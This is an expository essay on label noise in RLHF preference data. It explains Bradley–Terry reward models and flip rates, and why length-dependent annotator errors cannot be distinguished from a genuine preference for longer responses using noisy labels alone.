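# Why feature-dependent label noise in preference data cannot be identified from noisy labels alone

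## What a preference label records and when it is wrong

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to a chatbot's response. Developers build one from preference data: annotators see a prompt with two candidate responses and pick the better one, and the reward model learns scores that agree with their picks. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators sometimes pick the worse response. Statisticians call such errors label noise and have studied them for decades, mostly in classification problems such as sorting photographs. The errors are fairly easy to handle when they are equally likely on every item, but harder when they depend on the item's features, because a pattern of errors can then resemble a pattern of real preference. The best-known example is length.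 If annotators pick the longer response more often than not, we cannot tell from their picks alone whether they value length or mistake it for quality.

Suppose a prompt asks whether milk can go in the freezer. Response a is 150 words long. Response b takes 20 words to say yes, but leave some room in the container because milk expands as it freezes. The annotator picks a, and the dataset gains a row with the prompt, both responses and a label marking a as preferred. The row records that one person chose the longer response on one occasion, but not why. Perhaps a had advice on thawing that b lacked. Perhaps a gave the same advice as b, with a preamble and an offer of further help added. Or perhaps the annotator was in a hurry and chose the response that looked more thorough.

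A pair is a prompt and its two responses. The observed label is the response the annotator is recorded as choosing. The true label is the response that is better by whatever standard the reward model is meant to capture. An error occurs when the two labels differ. The length gap is the length of a minus the length of b, which is 130 words here.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), summarising earlier studies, reports that annotators tend to choose the longer response across several ways of collecting preferences. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, however, longer responses were only slightly more likely to win, and in most pairs the two responses had nearly the same length. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, found that people favoured the longer response when the length gap was moderate and the shorter one when the gap became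 too large. All of these findings are counts of choices. Describing human judgments as "confounded" by length, as *Reward Bias Substitution* does, requires the further assumption that annotators should not value length.

### From choices to rewards

The usual starting point for a reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each response to a prompt x a single number, its reward r, and sets

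P(a chosen over b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. The annotator picks a 50% of the time at a gap of 0, 73% at 1, 88% at 2, and 95% at 3. For negative gaps, the same percentages apply to the other response. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes each item as having a latent strength, which observed preferences reflect only noisily. The reward is the logarithm of that strength.

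In practice a reward model is often a language model with one extra output, a scalar head, which produces a number at the end of the response, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Training adjusts the model so as to make the average of the following loss small over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected)).

Here r̂ is the model's estimate of the reward. The loss is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores the chosen response 2 points below, in which case training pushes the scores strongly in the other direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

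Suppose annotators pick the longer response in 70% of a large group of pairs that look alike to the model. The average loss on these pairs is lowest when σ(gap) equals 0.70, which means a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A flexible enough model with enough data therefore reproduces the rate of the observed labels, including whatever share of that rate is due to error. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves a guarantee of this kind. Under smoothness conditions, a neural network trained with this loss converges to the true reward up to an additive constant. The theorem assumes that the labels come from the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. If they come from something else, the network cannot recover the reward that the developers had in mind.

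Adding a constant, such as 5, to the reward of every response to the milk question leaves the reward gaps unchanged, and so the choice probabilities too. Zhao proves that for any function c(x) of the prompt, the rewards r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) give exactly the same preference probabilities. A score of 7 is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

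### The flip rate and what it may depend on

In the theory of noisy labels, the flip rate is the probability that the observed label differs from the true one. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, write it as ρ_y(x) because it can depend on both the item's features, now denoted x, and its true label y. Noise models differ in how much they allow the rate to vary with x and y.

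Under uniform noise, every item has the same flip rate, say 10%, whatever its features or true label. Under class-conditional noise, the flip rate depends only on the true label. Annotators might label 5% of cats as dogs and 15% of dogs as cats, with the same rates for clear and blurred photographs. Feature-dependent noise, which much of the literature calls instance-dependent noise, lets the rate vary with the item's features. Im and Grigas give the example of a blurred image, which people mislabel more often than a clear version of it.

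Statisticians have a range of working corrections for class-conditional noise, in which the flip rate depends only on the true label. Few of these carry over usefully to preference data, because the label there depends on how the pair is laid out. A photograph is labeled "cat" because of what it shows, whereas the true label of a pair is "a is better" or "b is better", and which response is called a usually depends on the order on the screen. Class-conditional noise in preference data therefore describes an annotator who errs more often when the better response is in one position than in the other.

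This kind of position bias does exist. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that a language model annotator agreed with the human choice 63.03% of the time when the chosen response came first and 69.30% when it came second. If the human choice is taken as the true label, the average flip rates are about 37% and 31%. This is only partial evidence for class-conditional noise, which also requires the rate to be constant across all pairs within each position. Human annotators may have little position bias. *Cheems* found no significant position preference among people, while GPT-4o leaned towards the response placed later. If a dataset's builders shuffle the responses so that the better one comes first in half the pairs, and then assign the names a and b at random, both classes have the average of the two flip rates, about 34% in this example, and the noise is uniform.

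The class-conditional model can cover some length-dependent errors if every pair is sorted so that a is always the longer response. The true label then means "the longer one is better" or "the shorter one is better", and an annotator who errs more often in the second case fits the model. But the model still needs a single flip rate for every pair in which the shorter response is better, whether the length gap is 5 words or 500. The reversal that *Cheems* found at very large gaps makes a constant rate hard to believe. Errors that depend on the size of the length gap are feature-dependent noise, regardless of which response is called a.

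### Identifiable quantities and scarce data

A quantity is identifiable when the distribution of the observed data fixes it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal it. Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they give every possible dataset the same probability, and no quantity on which they disagree is identifiable. The constant c(x) is not identifiable from same-prompt comparisons, but this is harmless because no ranking of responses to the same prompt depends on it. What is identifiable also depends on the kind of data. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model does not require both responses to answer the same prompt. When an annotator compares an answer to one question with an answer to another, the two prompts' constants no longer cancel. If such comparisons link all the prompts, only one unknown constant remains for the whole dataset, whereas any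 number of same-prompt comparisons would leave one for each prompt.

Having too little data is a separate problem, which more labels can fix. If annotators pick the longer response in 70% of 1,000 pairs of one kind, the sampling error of that figure is about 1.4 percentage points. With a million pairs, it falls below 0.05 points. But the longer response may be truly better in 70% of the pairs, with no annotation errors, or it may be truly better in 60%, with annotators wrongly picking it in a quarter of the remaining pairs. Both cases produce the same 70% rate, so collecting more labels cannot distinguish them.

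Im and Grigas give the contrast a mathematical form. They compare a classifier trained on noisy labels with one trained on true labels, and show that with high probability the first one's risk (its average loss on true labels) exceeds the second one's by at most

3Cρ + 2G(n).

The term G(n) measures sampling error and shrinks to zero as the number of labels n grows. The term 3Cρ does not depend on n. Here ρ is an upper limit on the sum of the two flip rates for any item, and C is the most that a flipped label can change the loss, which is 1 if the loss counts mistakes. A proven lower bound shows that, with no clean labels and no stronger assumptions, every method has a worst case in which an error proportional to the noise level remains. The upper bound may still be pessimistic about the size of that error, and its factor of 3 looks larger than necessary.

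A reward model can learn to overvalue length even when every label is correct. Zhao describes annotators who prefer detailed answers because the terse ones on offer omit important qualifications. From these labels, the reward model may learn that length predicts preference, and the chatbot then produces needlessly long answers. The dataset has too few pairs in which a long answer adds nothing, and collecting such pairs, with correct labels, would repair the reward model. If annotators wrongly pick the longer response in the new pairs too, collecting more of them will not help, because the problem is then missing identifiability rather than scarce data.

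### Four standards for the true label

All of this assumes that a pair has a true label. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Humans Help LLMs* that preference annotation, unlike image classification, typically has no "true label", because different annotators may legitimately hold different preferences. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say much the same about language tasks in general in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. This is a good objection to quoting an error rate without saying what counts as an error. But error can still be defined. Researchers use at least four standards, often without naming them, and each gives the flip rate a definite meaning.

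Under the strictest definition, the true label is the response with the higher reward, and any other choice is a mistake. Experimenters who simulate annotators can apply this definition because they know the reward function. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a large existing reward model as the "gold" standard, and in its noiseless condition the response with the higher gold reward was always labeled as preferred.

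A more lenient standard accepts any random draw from the Bradley–Terry model. At a reward gap of 1, an ideal annotator picks the worse response 27% of the time, and none of those picks is an error. Under this standard, an annotator errs only when the rate of such picks differs from the model's probability. The two standards are easy to confuse, as *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) shows. It defines an "oracle" teacher whose ground-truth labels are drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, then notes that the oracle can also be deterministic and choose by the sign of the reward gap. The paper uses the same name, the noise function, for the chance of a mistaken flip in both versions, although a flip reverses a random draw in the first and the choice of the higher-reward response in the second.

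Other researchers take the true label to be what the annotator would choose with time to think, or after trying the advice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that preference labels are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for waiting because a one-off judgment at the time of the conversation can mislead when the consequences of a response come later. But it is hard to say when reflection is over. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) judges an outcome by the person's preferences at the time of evaluation, and acknowledges that the verdict therefore depends on the chosen horizon. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) goes further and treats reflection as the process that forms a preference in a new situation. If that is right, annotators who label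 in a hurry sometimes have not yet formed a considered preference that the label could misreport.

The population standard uses many judges instead of one. Liu and colleagues read the preference probability for a pair as the share of the whole population that prefers one response, and one annotator's label as a random draw from that population. The reward model's target is then that share. Someone who still wants one better response per pair can use the majority's choice, but then if 60% prefer a, an honest annotator from the other 40% counts as mistaken. Zhao warns that a majority label may hide serious harm to a minority, and that averaging can erase the disagreement that is most important to keep.

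The set-up of Im and Grigas allows all four, since the true label can itself be random given the item's features. Under the sign of the gap, the probability that a is truly better is always 0 or 1. Under the Bradley–Terry draw it is σ(gap), and under the population standard it is the share. The Bradley–Terry formula does not determine which of these readings is right. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each response has a fixed utility and that each annotator adds a personal bias to each utility before picking the larger sum. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the choice probability is σ(gap). They call the personal term a bias, but the algebra would be the same if it were called a taste, and then the same labels would contain no errors. They also mention that the same formula follows if the randomness is in the comparison instead of in the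 annotators.

Developers have some influence over which standard their annotators apply. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing the wording of the question shifted people's expressed preferences towards the preference model the experimenters had chosen. Two annotators may disagree and both be correct if one is asked "Which response is better?" and the other is asked "Which response would you rather have received?"

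### Error near ties

A good deal turns on the choice between the sign of the gap and the Bradley–Terry draw. Take a pool of annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and grade them by the sign of the gap. They pick the worse response with probability

1 / (1 + e^|gap|).

The flip rate is 47.5% at a reward gap of 0.1, 27% at a gap of 1 and under 5% at a gap of 3. Because the rate varies from pair to pair, the ordinary randomness of the Bradley–Terry model is already feature-dependent noise by this standard, and it is worst near ties. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this standard. If annotators label a pair correctly 90% of the time, halving the reward gap lowers their accuracy to 75%.

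In a realistic dataset, many labels can disagree with the sign of the reward gap. Aouad and colleagues drew Bradley–Terry labels for 300,000 pairs of responses, all written by one language model, and 33.6% of the labels differed from their noiseless counterparts. Sun and colleagues calculate a similar rate: if rewards within a prompt follow a normal distribution with variance 1, about 67.5% of the labels are correct. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that puts preference noise above 20% in many datasets. The simulation by Aouad and colleagues has far more noise than that, even without careless annotators, if the sign of the gap defines the correct label, but it has no noise if the Bradley–Terry draw does.

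Error of this kind is mostly harmless, however large the percentage, because more data corrects it, as it does the error from having too few comparisons. The flip rate stays below one half at every gap other than zero, so if many annotators judged the same pair, most of them would pick the better response. The rate also depends only on the size of the gap, so it is the same whether the better response is the longer or the shorter one. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on the noisy labels and used them to select responses. The quality of the selected responses still grew with the number of comparisons along nearly the same curve as with noiseless labels, though the fit was slightly looser, and they suggest that the noise would average out with more samples.

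Li and colleagues also simulate a teacher who always mislabels the closest pairs, up to a set share of the dataset, so asking again about one of those pairs produces the same wrong label.

### Three ways to fill in one row

We can apply these standards to the milk question. In each version below, the annotator picks the 150-word response and the dataset records the same label.

Suppose first that the long response contains more information, telling the reader to thaw the milk in the refrigerator and to shake it if the fat has separated. If the reward model is meant to capture usefulness, the reward gap is positive and the pick agrees with its sign. The pick is also the more likely Bradley–Terry draw. Most annotators would stand by it on reflection, although someone in a hurry might not, and most of a population would probably agree with it. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward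 Model in RLHF* (2025) observes that length and quality go together in such cases because thorough explanations tend to earn higher ratings than vague ones and are naturally longer. How much credit length deserves beyond that is disputed.

Now suppose the long response only adds padding to the same 20 words of advice, and an annotator reads it carefully and still picks it. Suppose also that the padding wastes the reader's time and puts the long response 1 point of reward below the short one. The label is wrong if correctness depends on the sign of the reward gap. It may be correct under the Bradley–Terry standard, because careful annotators pick the worse response in 27% of such pairs. Only the total over many padded pairs could show an excess, and only to someone who already knew the gap. The reflection standard could go either way, because some annotators would change their minds if shown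 the two texts with the padding struck out, and others would say that they liked the friendly tone. If 60% of people like the padded response, the population standard makes the label correct, even if most of that 60% would reconsider after a minute's thought. Using the population's considered preferences instead would merge the population and reflection standards.

The hurried annotator picks the longer response without reading either one. When the longer response is more informative, the label is correct, because the flip rate depends on whether the label matches the correct one, not on how the annotator chose it. When the extra length is padding and the shorter response is better, the label is wrong because it contradicts the sign of the quality gap. An annotator who always picks the longer response has a flip rate of 0 where that response is better and 1 where the shorter one is better.

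Common models of carelessness leave out the annotator who relies on length. Liu and colleagues describe an inattentive annotator who tosses a coin. The paper on golden questions by Liu and colleagues adds a variant in which low effort multiplies every reward gap by a number between 0 and 1. In both models, carelessness moves the choice probability towards one half but never past it. Sun and colleagues make a similar, more general assumption that the chance of a correct label is at least one half and rises with the size of the reward gap. Two pairs with equal gaps must then have equal flip rates, even if the better response is the longer one in the first pair and the shorter one in the second. An annotator who relies on length would flip labels at different rates in those two pairs.

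Suppose each pair has a short response and a padded one, the short response's reward is higher by 1, and 40% of annotators are inattentive. The short response wins 64% of the labels if the inattentive annotators choose at random, but only 44% if they choose the longer response. In the second case, a reward model that fits the labels will score the padded response higher. The padded response wins a majority once more than about 32% of annotators choose by length.

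Even here, hurried annotators' labels can be correct under the population standard. The chatbot's users may also skim and be content with whatever looks thorough. If the reward model is meant to predict what such readers will choose at a glance, the annotators are a fair sample of them.

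## Why one noisy label per item leaves the error rate undetermined

The two explanations of a 70% rate for the longer response are one case of a problem that arises whenever items have two possible labels, positive and negative. In preference data, each item is a pair of responses, and the positive label means "a is better".

### One equation, three unknowns

Let p be the probability that an item's true label is positive, given its features. Let e₊ be the flip rate when the true label is positive, and e₋ the flip rate when it is negative. A positive label can enter the dataset in two ways. Either the true label is positive and escapes error, which has probability (1 − e₊)p, or the true label is negative and flips, which has probability e₋(1 − p). The probability q of observing a positive label is the sum:

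q = (1 − e₊)p + e₋(1 − p).

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, build their analysis on this equation, as do Im and Grigas. Li and colleagues use a simpler form for preference data, where a pair's flip rate is the same whichever option is truly better (e₊ = e₋).

Under feature-dependent noise, p, e₊ and e₋ can all change from item to item, and the labels depend on them only through q. Each item therefore gives one equation in three unknowns. Even q has to be estimated, because each item has only a single yes-or-no label. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, point out that regression tools can estimate it from the features. Suppose they give us q exactly for every item.

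Liu, Cheng and Zhang give an example with q = 0.7, which corresponds to 70 positive labels among 100 items that look alike. If all the items are truly positive (p = 1), annotators produce this count by flipping 30% of the labels. If 70 items are truly positive and 30 truly negative (p = 0.7), annotators produce the same count with flip rates of 0.1 for positive items and 0.233 for negative ones, because they label 63 positive items correctly and 7 negative items wrongly. Annotators who never err would also produce 70 positive labels from this mixture. The share of wrong labels is 30% in the first case, 14% in the second and zero in the third.

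### All the explanations of an observed 0.7

These are a few of infinitely many solutions. The table gives a wider selection, and every row satisfies the equation with q = 0.7.

| True probability p | e₊ | e₋ | What the annotators do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | any value | mislabel 30% of the items, all of them positive |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | make no errors |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.233 | make errors of both kinds |
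| 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | mislabel half of the negative items |
| 0 | any value | 0.7 | mislabel 70% of the items, all of them negative |
| any value | 0.3 | 0.7 | ignore the item and answer "positive" 70% of the time |

The bottom row works for any p, because annotators who ignore the item produce the same labels whatever the truth is. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) uses this construction to show that any true probabilities can produce any observed ones under some set of flip rates.

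We can picture each explanation as a point in a cube whose axes are p, e₊ and e₋. The explanations of an observed 0.7 form a surface that stretches from the p = 0 side to the p = 1 side. If we know q only to within a percentage point, the possible explanations fill a thin slab around this surface. More data of this kind makes the slab thinner, but it still reaches from one side to the other. Several independent labels for the same item would supply further equations through their pattern of agreement, and Liu, Cheng and Zhang prove that three labels can be enough.

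Some rows of the table look far-fetched, and it is tempting to rule them out. Menon and colleagues require e₊ + e₋ to be less than 1 at every item. At a sum of exactly 1 the equation reduces to q = e₋, and the labels carry no information about p. The requirement also excludes the mirror image of each explanation, such as p = 0.3 with every label reversed. Anyone who knows both flip rates can then solve for the true probability:

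p = (q − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋).

This requirement does not narrow down p for someone who does not know the flip rates. At q = 0.7, it allows any e₊ up to 0.3 with any e₋ up to 0.7, except both limits at once, so p can be anything from 0 to 1. Assuming that each flip rate is below one half helps a little, because p must then be above 0.4, but the negative label could still be more probable.

By the same formula, correcting for the wrong flip rates can turn a moderate preference into a certainty. If annotators make no errors and p is 0.7, a correction that assumes flip rates of 0.3 for both labels estimates p as 1.

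A much stronger assumption is that each item has one flip rate e, below one half, that applies whichever label is true. The rate may still vary freely between items. The equation then becomes

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

If the error rate e is below one half, errors bring the two labels' probabilities closer together, but the more probable observed label is still the more probable true label. For example, if a label is observed with probability q = 0.7, the probability p that it is the true label must lie between 0.7 and 1. Menon and colleagues prove that under this assumption, a method that learns to classify the noisy labels as well as possible also learns to classify the true ones, even when e is unknown.

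This is less reassuring for reward models, which have to fit probabilities as well as pick winners. Menon and colleagues show that using any cut-off other than one half requires knowing e. Suppose a developer wants to keep only the pairs in which a is truly better with probability above 0.8. The right cut-off for q is 0.74 if e is 0.1, but 0.62 if e is 0.3. The assumption also fails for annotators who favour longer responses, because their e₋ is larger than their e₊ when a is the longer response.

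The shortage of equations is worse with more than two labels. With ten labels, each item gives 9 independent equations for 99 unknowns. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) gives an example with three labels whose observed probabilities are 25%, 45% and 30%. The true probabilities could be about 18%, 59% and 23% under one set of flip rates, or about 13%, 70% and 17% under another. Researchers have not resolved this ambiguity without extra assumptions, and *MIND* (2026) still describes it as a core challenge for work on feature-dependent noise.

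### How a constant flip rate lets items share information

Class-conditional noise is easier because every item has the same e₊ and the same e₋. A thousand items then give 1,000 equations in 1,002 unknowns, compared with 3,000 unknowns under feature-dependent noise. There are always two more unknowns than equations, however many items we add.

When the error rates are constant, the items also constrain one another. As long as e₊ + e₋ is below 1, the equation keeps q between e₋ and 1 − e₊ at every item. If the observed probabilities in a dataset range from 0.2 to 0.9, then e₋ is at most 0.2 and e₊ is at most 0.1 for all items. The true probability at the item with q = 0.7 must therefore lie between 0.625 and 0.778. If the error rates could vary by item, it could be anything from 0 to 1.

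Even constant flip rates are not identifiable without further structure, as *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows with a two-class example. In our dataset, annotators might make no errors, in which case the true probabilities range from 0.2 to 0.9. But if we also know that some items are certainly positive and others certainly negative, the extremes of q must come from those items. Then e₋ is 0.2, e₊ is 0.1, and the item with q = 0.7 has a true probability of about 0.714.

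*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) proves a more general result. It assumes that most observed labels are correct and that the two true classes are "mutually irreducible", meaning that neither class is a blend of the other class and something else. Under these assumptions, exactly one pair of true classes fits the data. The paper describes this solution as, in a certain sense, the maximal denoising of the observed data. In our example, the solution attributes as much of the uncertainty to error as constant flip rates allow. The data cannot confirm this attribution, because annotators who make no errors on truly ambiguous items would produce the same observed probabilities.

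Data can refute a claim that flip rates are constant. If someone proposes a rate of 0.3 for both labels on every item, a single item with q = 0.9 disproves it, since the formula would give an impossible p = 1.5. But if the rate may change from item to item, annotators may have been more careful with that item, and no observed probability can rule this out. Im and Grigas cite Chen and colleagues (2021), who devised a test for constant flip rates and concluded that real datasets do not have them.

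If the error rates can vary freely from item to item, one item's label gives no information about another item's rates. An item with q = 0.9 must have an e₊ of at most 0.1, but this doesn't constrain the item with q = 0.7. Each new item adds one equation and three unknowns, so another thousand items widen the gap between unknowns and equations by 2,000.

Some assumptions fall between these extremes. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that items with similar features have similar flip rates, because otherwise the rates have too many degrees of freedom to estimate. Another option is to sort items into groups that each share one set of rates, but the grouping has to be right. Liu, Cheng and Zhang prove that if we wrongly merge two groups, our combined error in estimating their flip rates is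 at least proportional to the difference between those rates.

### Learning from the labels anyway

Developers could live with an unknown flip rate if training on the noisy labels still taught a model which response is better. Zhu and colleagues work out when this is possible, using a quantity they call relative signal strength. For two labels it is

(q − ½) / (p − ½), or 0 if this ratio is negative.

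The numerator is the observed margin in favour of the positive label, and the denominator is the true margin. If the two margins have opposite signs, the strength is 0 and the labels are misleading. If p is exactly one half, the strength counts as infinite, because both answers are equally good.

If the observed value is 0.7, the signal strength is 0.4 when p is 1, 1 when p is 0.7, 2 when p is 0.6, and 0 when p is 0.4. The strength can exceed 1 because errors sometimes exaggerate a true preference. So the noisy labels do not determine the signal strength either.

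Zhu and colleagues then choose a threshold κ and consider every problem in which at most a share ε of the items have a strength of κ or less. They measure a classifier by its excess error, which is how much more often it is wrong than the best classifier that knows p everywhere. For any learning method, they prove, some problem of this kind leaves an expected excess error of at least

ε/2 + a term of order 1/(κ√n),

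where n is the number of labels. Only the second term shrinks as n grows. If 10% of the items have weak signal, the worst-case excess error is at least 5 percentage points at any sample size. With K labels instead of two, ε/2 becomes (1 − 1/K)ε.

To derive the permanent term, suppose one kind of item makes up a share ε of the data and annotators always label it positive. These items could be truly positive, in which case the annotators are always right, or truly negative, in which case they are always wrong. The learner receives the same data in both cases. If it gives all these items the same label, it is wrong about the whole share ε in one of the two cases. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected error of ε/2 in both, and no strategy can guarantee less.

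Im and Grigas exclude the extreme case of annotators who are always wrong about some items by keeping the sum of the flip rates below 1. They still prove a permanent worst-case error of at least ρ/16, where ρ is the upper limit on the sum.

Weak signal causes permanent error only on items where the signal is zero. If the observed margin is small but points the right way, enough labels will reveal its direction. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of their result in which the error that remains with unlimited data is at most the share of items with no signal. This version requires an extra condition on how common very weak signals are.

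### Why ignoring the noise is nearly optimal

The simplest response to noisy labels is to train as if they were clean. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected excess error of this method is at most

ε + a term of order √(V/n)/κ,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here V measures how flexible the family of classifiers is, and the family must include the best classifier for the noisy labels. With unlimited data, then, ignoring the noise costs at most ε in the worst case, while no method can guarantee less than ε/2.

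The upper bound follows from treating the weak-signal items and the rest separately. The classifier might get every weak-signal item wrong, which adds at most ε to the error on true labels. On any other item, choosing the less probable answer raises the error on noisy labels by 2|q − ½| and the error on true labels by 2|p − ½|. The ratio of the first increase to the second is the signal strength, which is above κ. On these items, the excess error on true labels is therefore less than 1/κ times the excess error on noisy labels, which ordinary training reduces towards zero. At κ = 0.4, the multiplier is 2.5. About six times as many labels offset it, because the excess error on noisy labels falls in proportion to 1/√n.

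The remaining factor of two comes from whether the learner knows which items have weak signal. In the proof of the lower bound, the learner could know this and toss a coin on those items. A learner that ignores the noise follows the labels on every item, including those with misleading labels. Zhu and colleagues note that it is unrealistic to expect a learner to know where the signal is weak.

Im and Grigas also conclude that plain training has the best possible worst-case error, up to a constant factor, but they measure the noise differently. Suppose annotators flip each of the two labels 30% of the time at every item. The two flip rates sum to 0.6, so the term in their upper bound that does not shrink with more data, 3Cρ, is 1.8 when the loss counts mistakes. The bound is then uninformative, because no error rate can exceed 1. Yet the relative signal strength is 0.4 at every item, so for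 any κ below 0.4 the weak-signal share ε is zero and the excess error disappears with enough data. The error that remains depends on where labels are wrong more often than right, which the overall number of wrong labels does not show.

### What the worst case leaves open

A lower bound of this kind guarantees that every method has some problem it does badly on, but it doesn't show that a particular dataset is hard. Zhu and colleagues call a problem immune to label noise if the most probable observed label is also the most probable true label for every item. Training without any noise correction then leaves no error that persists however much data is added. For two labels, they show that immunity is guaranteed for all true label probabilities only if the two flip rates are equal and below one half for each item. This is the same case in which errors shrink the margin without reversing it.

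If an item's features fully determine its true label, immunity requires only that each flip rate be below one half. This applies to preference data when the true label is the response with the higher reward. Annotators can then mislabel some pairs 45% of the time and others 5% of the time, and a model with enough data can still learn which response in each pair is better. The condition can fail when annotators rely on length. In the earlier example of padded responses, it fails once about 32% of annotators choose by length.

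Human labels can contain many errors and still train an accurate classifier. Zhu and colleagues studied CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs that human annotators labeled with one of ten classes. In its noisiest version, 40.21% of the labels are wrong. They trained one classifier on clean labels and another on the noisy ones, compared the predicted probabilities, and conjectured that the noisy labels carry no signal for at most 4% of the photographs. A simple classifier with no correction for noise reached 95.71% accuracy when trained on the noisiest labels, against 98.69% when trained on labels aggregated from several annotators.

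Label noise may do more harm in preference data than in image classification. With ten classes, the wrong labels for a photograph of a cat can be spread over nine alternatives, so "cat" can be the most common label with well under half the total. In a preference pair, every wrong label goes to the same alternative, so the correct response needs more than half the labels to come first. The 4% estimate also required clean labels. A developer who has only noisy labels cannot calculate ε, because the same dataset can be consistent with no weak-signal items and with a large share of them.

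Other methods can still be useful despite the bounds. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a large neural network trained directly on noisy labels often overfits them, and that more elaborate methods do much better. Their own results came from a linear classifier trained on features that another network had extracted without using the noisy labels. ProMix scored higher than this classifier on the noisiest labels, at 96.34%. Such methods typically add an assumption. One common heuristic treats items with a small training loss as correctly labeled, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that it can neglect hard, informative examples near the boundary between classes.

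A method based on a true assumption can do better than the worst-case bound, but any accuracy it gains in one of the proof's two worlds is lost in the other. Suppose the items in question are pairs in which annotators always pick the longer response. A method that discounts length gets all of them right if the annotators are mistaking length for quality, and all of them wrong if the longer responses really are better.

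## How a length-dependent error rate reproduces a preference for length

Reward models add the Bradley–Terry model to the general theory of noisy labels, but this extra structure does not separate a real preference for length from labeling errors. For any real preference for longer responses, some pattern of errors produces exactly the same labels, and a reward model fits them equally well in either case.

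### Two annotators with the same labels

Let ℓ be the length of a response in words and r its reward for everything except length. In each pair, let a be the longer response, so the length gap g is positive, and let d be the gap in r.

Annotator 1 values length and makes no errors. Each word adds a positive amount β to the reward, so a response of ℓ words has reward r + βℓ, and the reward gap of a pair is d + βg. Annotator 1 therefore picks the longer response with probability σ(d + βg).

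Annotator 2 gives length no credit. The true label is now a Bradley–Terry draw based on r alone, so the longer response is truly better with probability σ(d). In those cases annotator 2 labels the pair correctly. When the shorter response is truly better, annotator 2 wrongly picks the longer one with probability e. The total probability of picking the longer response is

σ(d) + e(1 − σ(d)).

We can now ask which flip rate e makes this equal to σ(d + βg). Because 1 − σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(t)), the answer is

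e = 1 − (1 + exp(d)) / (1 + exp(d + βg)).

This is always a possible flip rate. Since βg is positive, the denominator is larger than the numerator, so both the fraction and e lie between 0 and 1. With these flip rates, the two annotators pick the longer response with the same probability in every pair, so the two explanations are observationally equivalent.

The table shows this for a length term of βg = ln 3 (about 1.1), which triples the odds that the longer response wins.

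| Gap d apart from length | Longer response truly better, for annotator 2 | Flip rate e when the shorter is truly better | Both annotators pick the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln 3 | 25% | 1/3 | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 1/2 | 75% |
| ln 3 | 75% | 3/5 | 90% |

In 100 pairs from the middle row, annotator 1 picks the longer response 75 times, and all 100 labels are correct. For annotator 2, the longer response is truly better in only 50 pairs. Annotator 2 labels those correctly but also picks the longer response in 25 of the other 50, so a quarter of annotator 2's labels are wrong. Both annotators pick the longer response 75 times and the shorter one 25 times.

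The flip rate rises from 1/3 to 3/5 across the three rows, even though the length gap could be the same in all of them. The errors in this construction therefore depend on the reward gap as well as on length.

A simple mistake can produce this error rate. If annotator 2 mistakes length for substance, they overestimate the quality of every response by βℓ, while the random part of their judgment is unchanged. They then pick the longer response with probability σ(d + βg), and the formula for e gives how often this choice differs from the true label. Sun and colleagues' derivation of the Bradley–Terry model already includes annotator bias, and the only change here is that part of the bias grows with length.

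The equivalence also holds if the sign of the reward gap defines the true label. Annotator 2's flip rate is then 50% in the first row, where the shorter response is always better. In the last row it is 10%, and the errors are annotator 2's choices of the shorter response.

### Dividing the length coefficient

Annotators 1 and 2 are two members of a large family. Suppose the labels show a length coefficient of β, and suppose that each word is really worth γ. If γ is smaller than β, annotators must err towards longer responses, and the flip rate when the shorter response is truly better is

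e = 1 − (1 + exp(d + γg)) / (1 + exp(d + βg)).

Setting γ = β gives annotator 1, and γ = 0 gives annotator 2. A developer can choose any value in between, assigning part of the coefficient to preference and the rest to error.

The value of γ can also be larger than β. Annotators then like length even more than their labels suggest, but sometimes pick the shorter response by mistake, perhaps because they give up on long texts. When the longer response is truly better, they must flip the label with probability

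1 − σ(d + βg) / σ(d + γg),

which also lies between 0 and 1. The next table gives five members of the family for pairs that are equal apart from length, where annotators pick the longer response 75% of the time.

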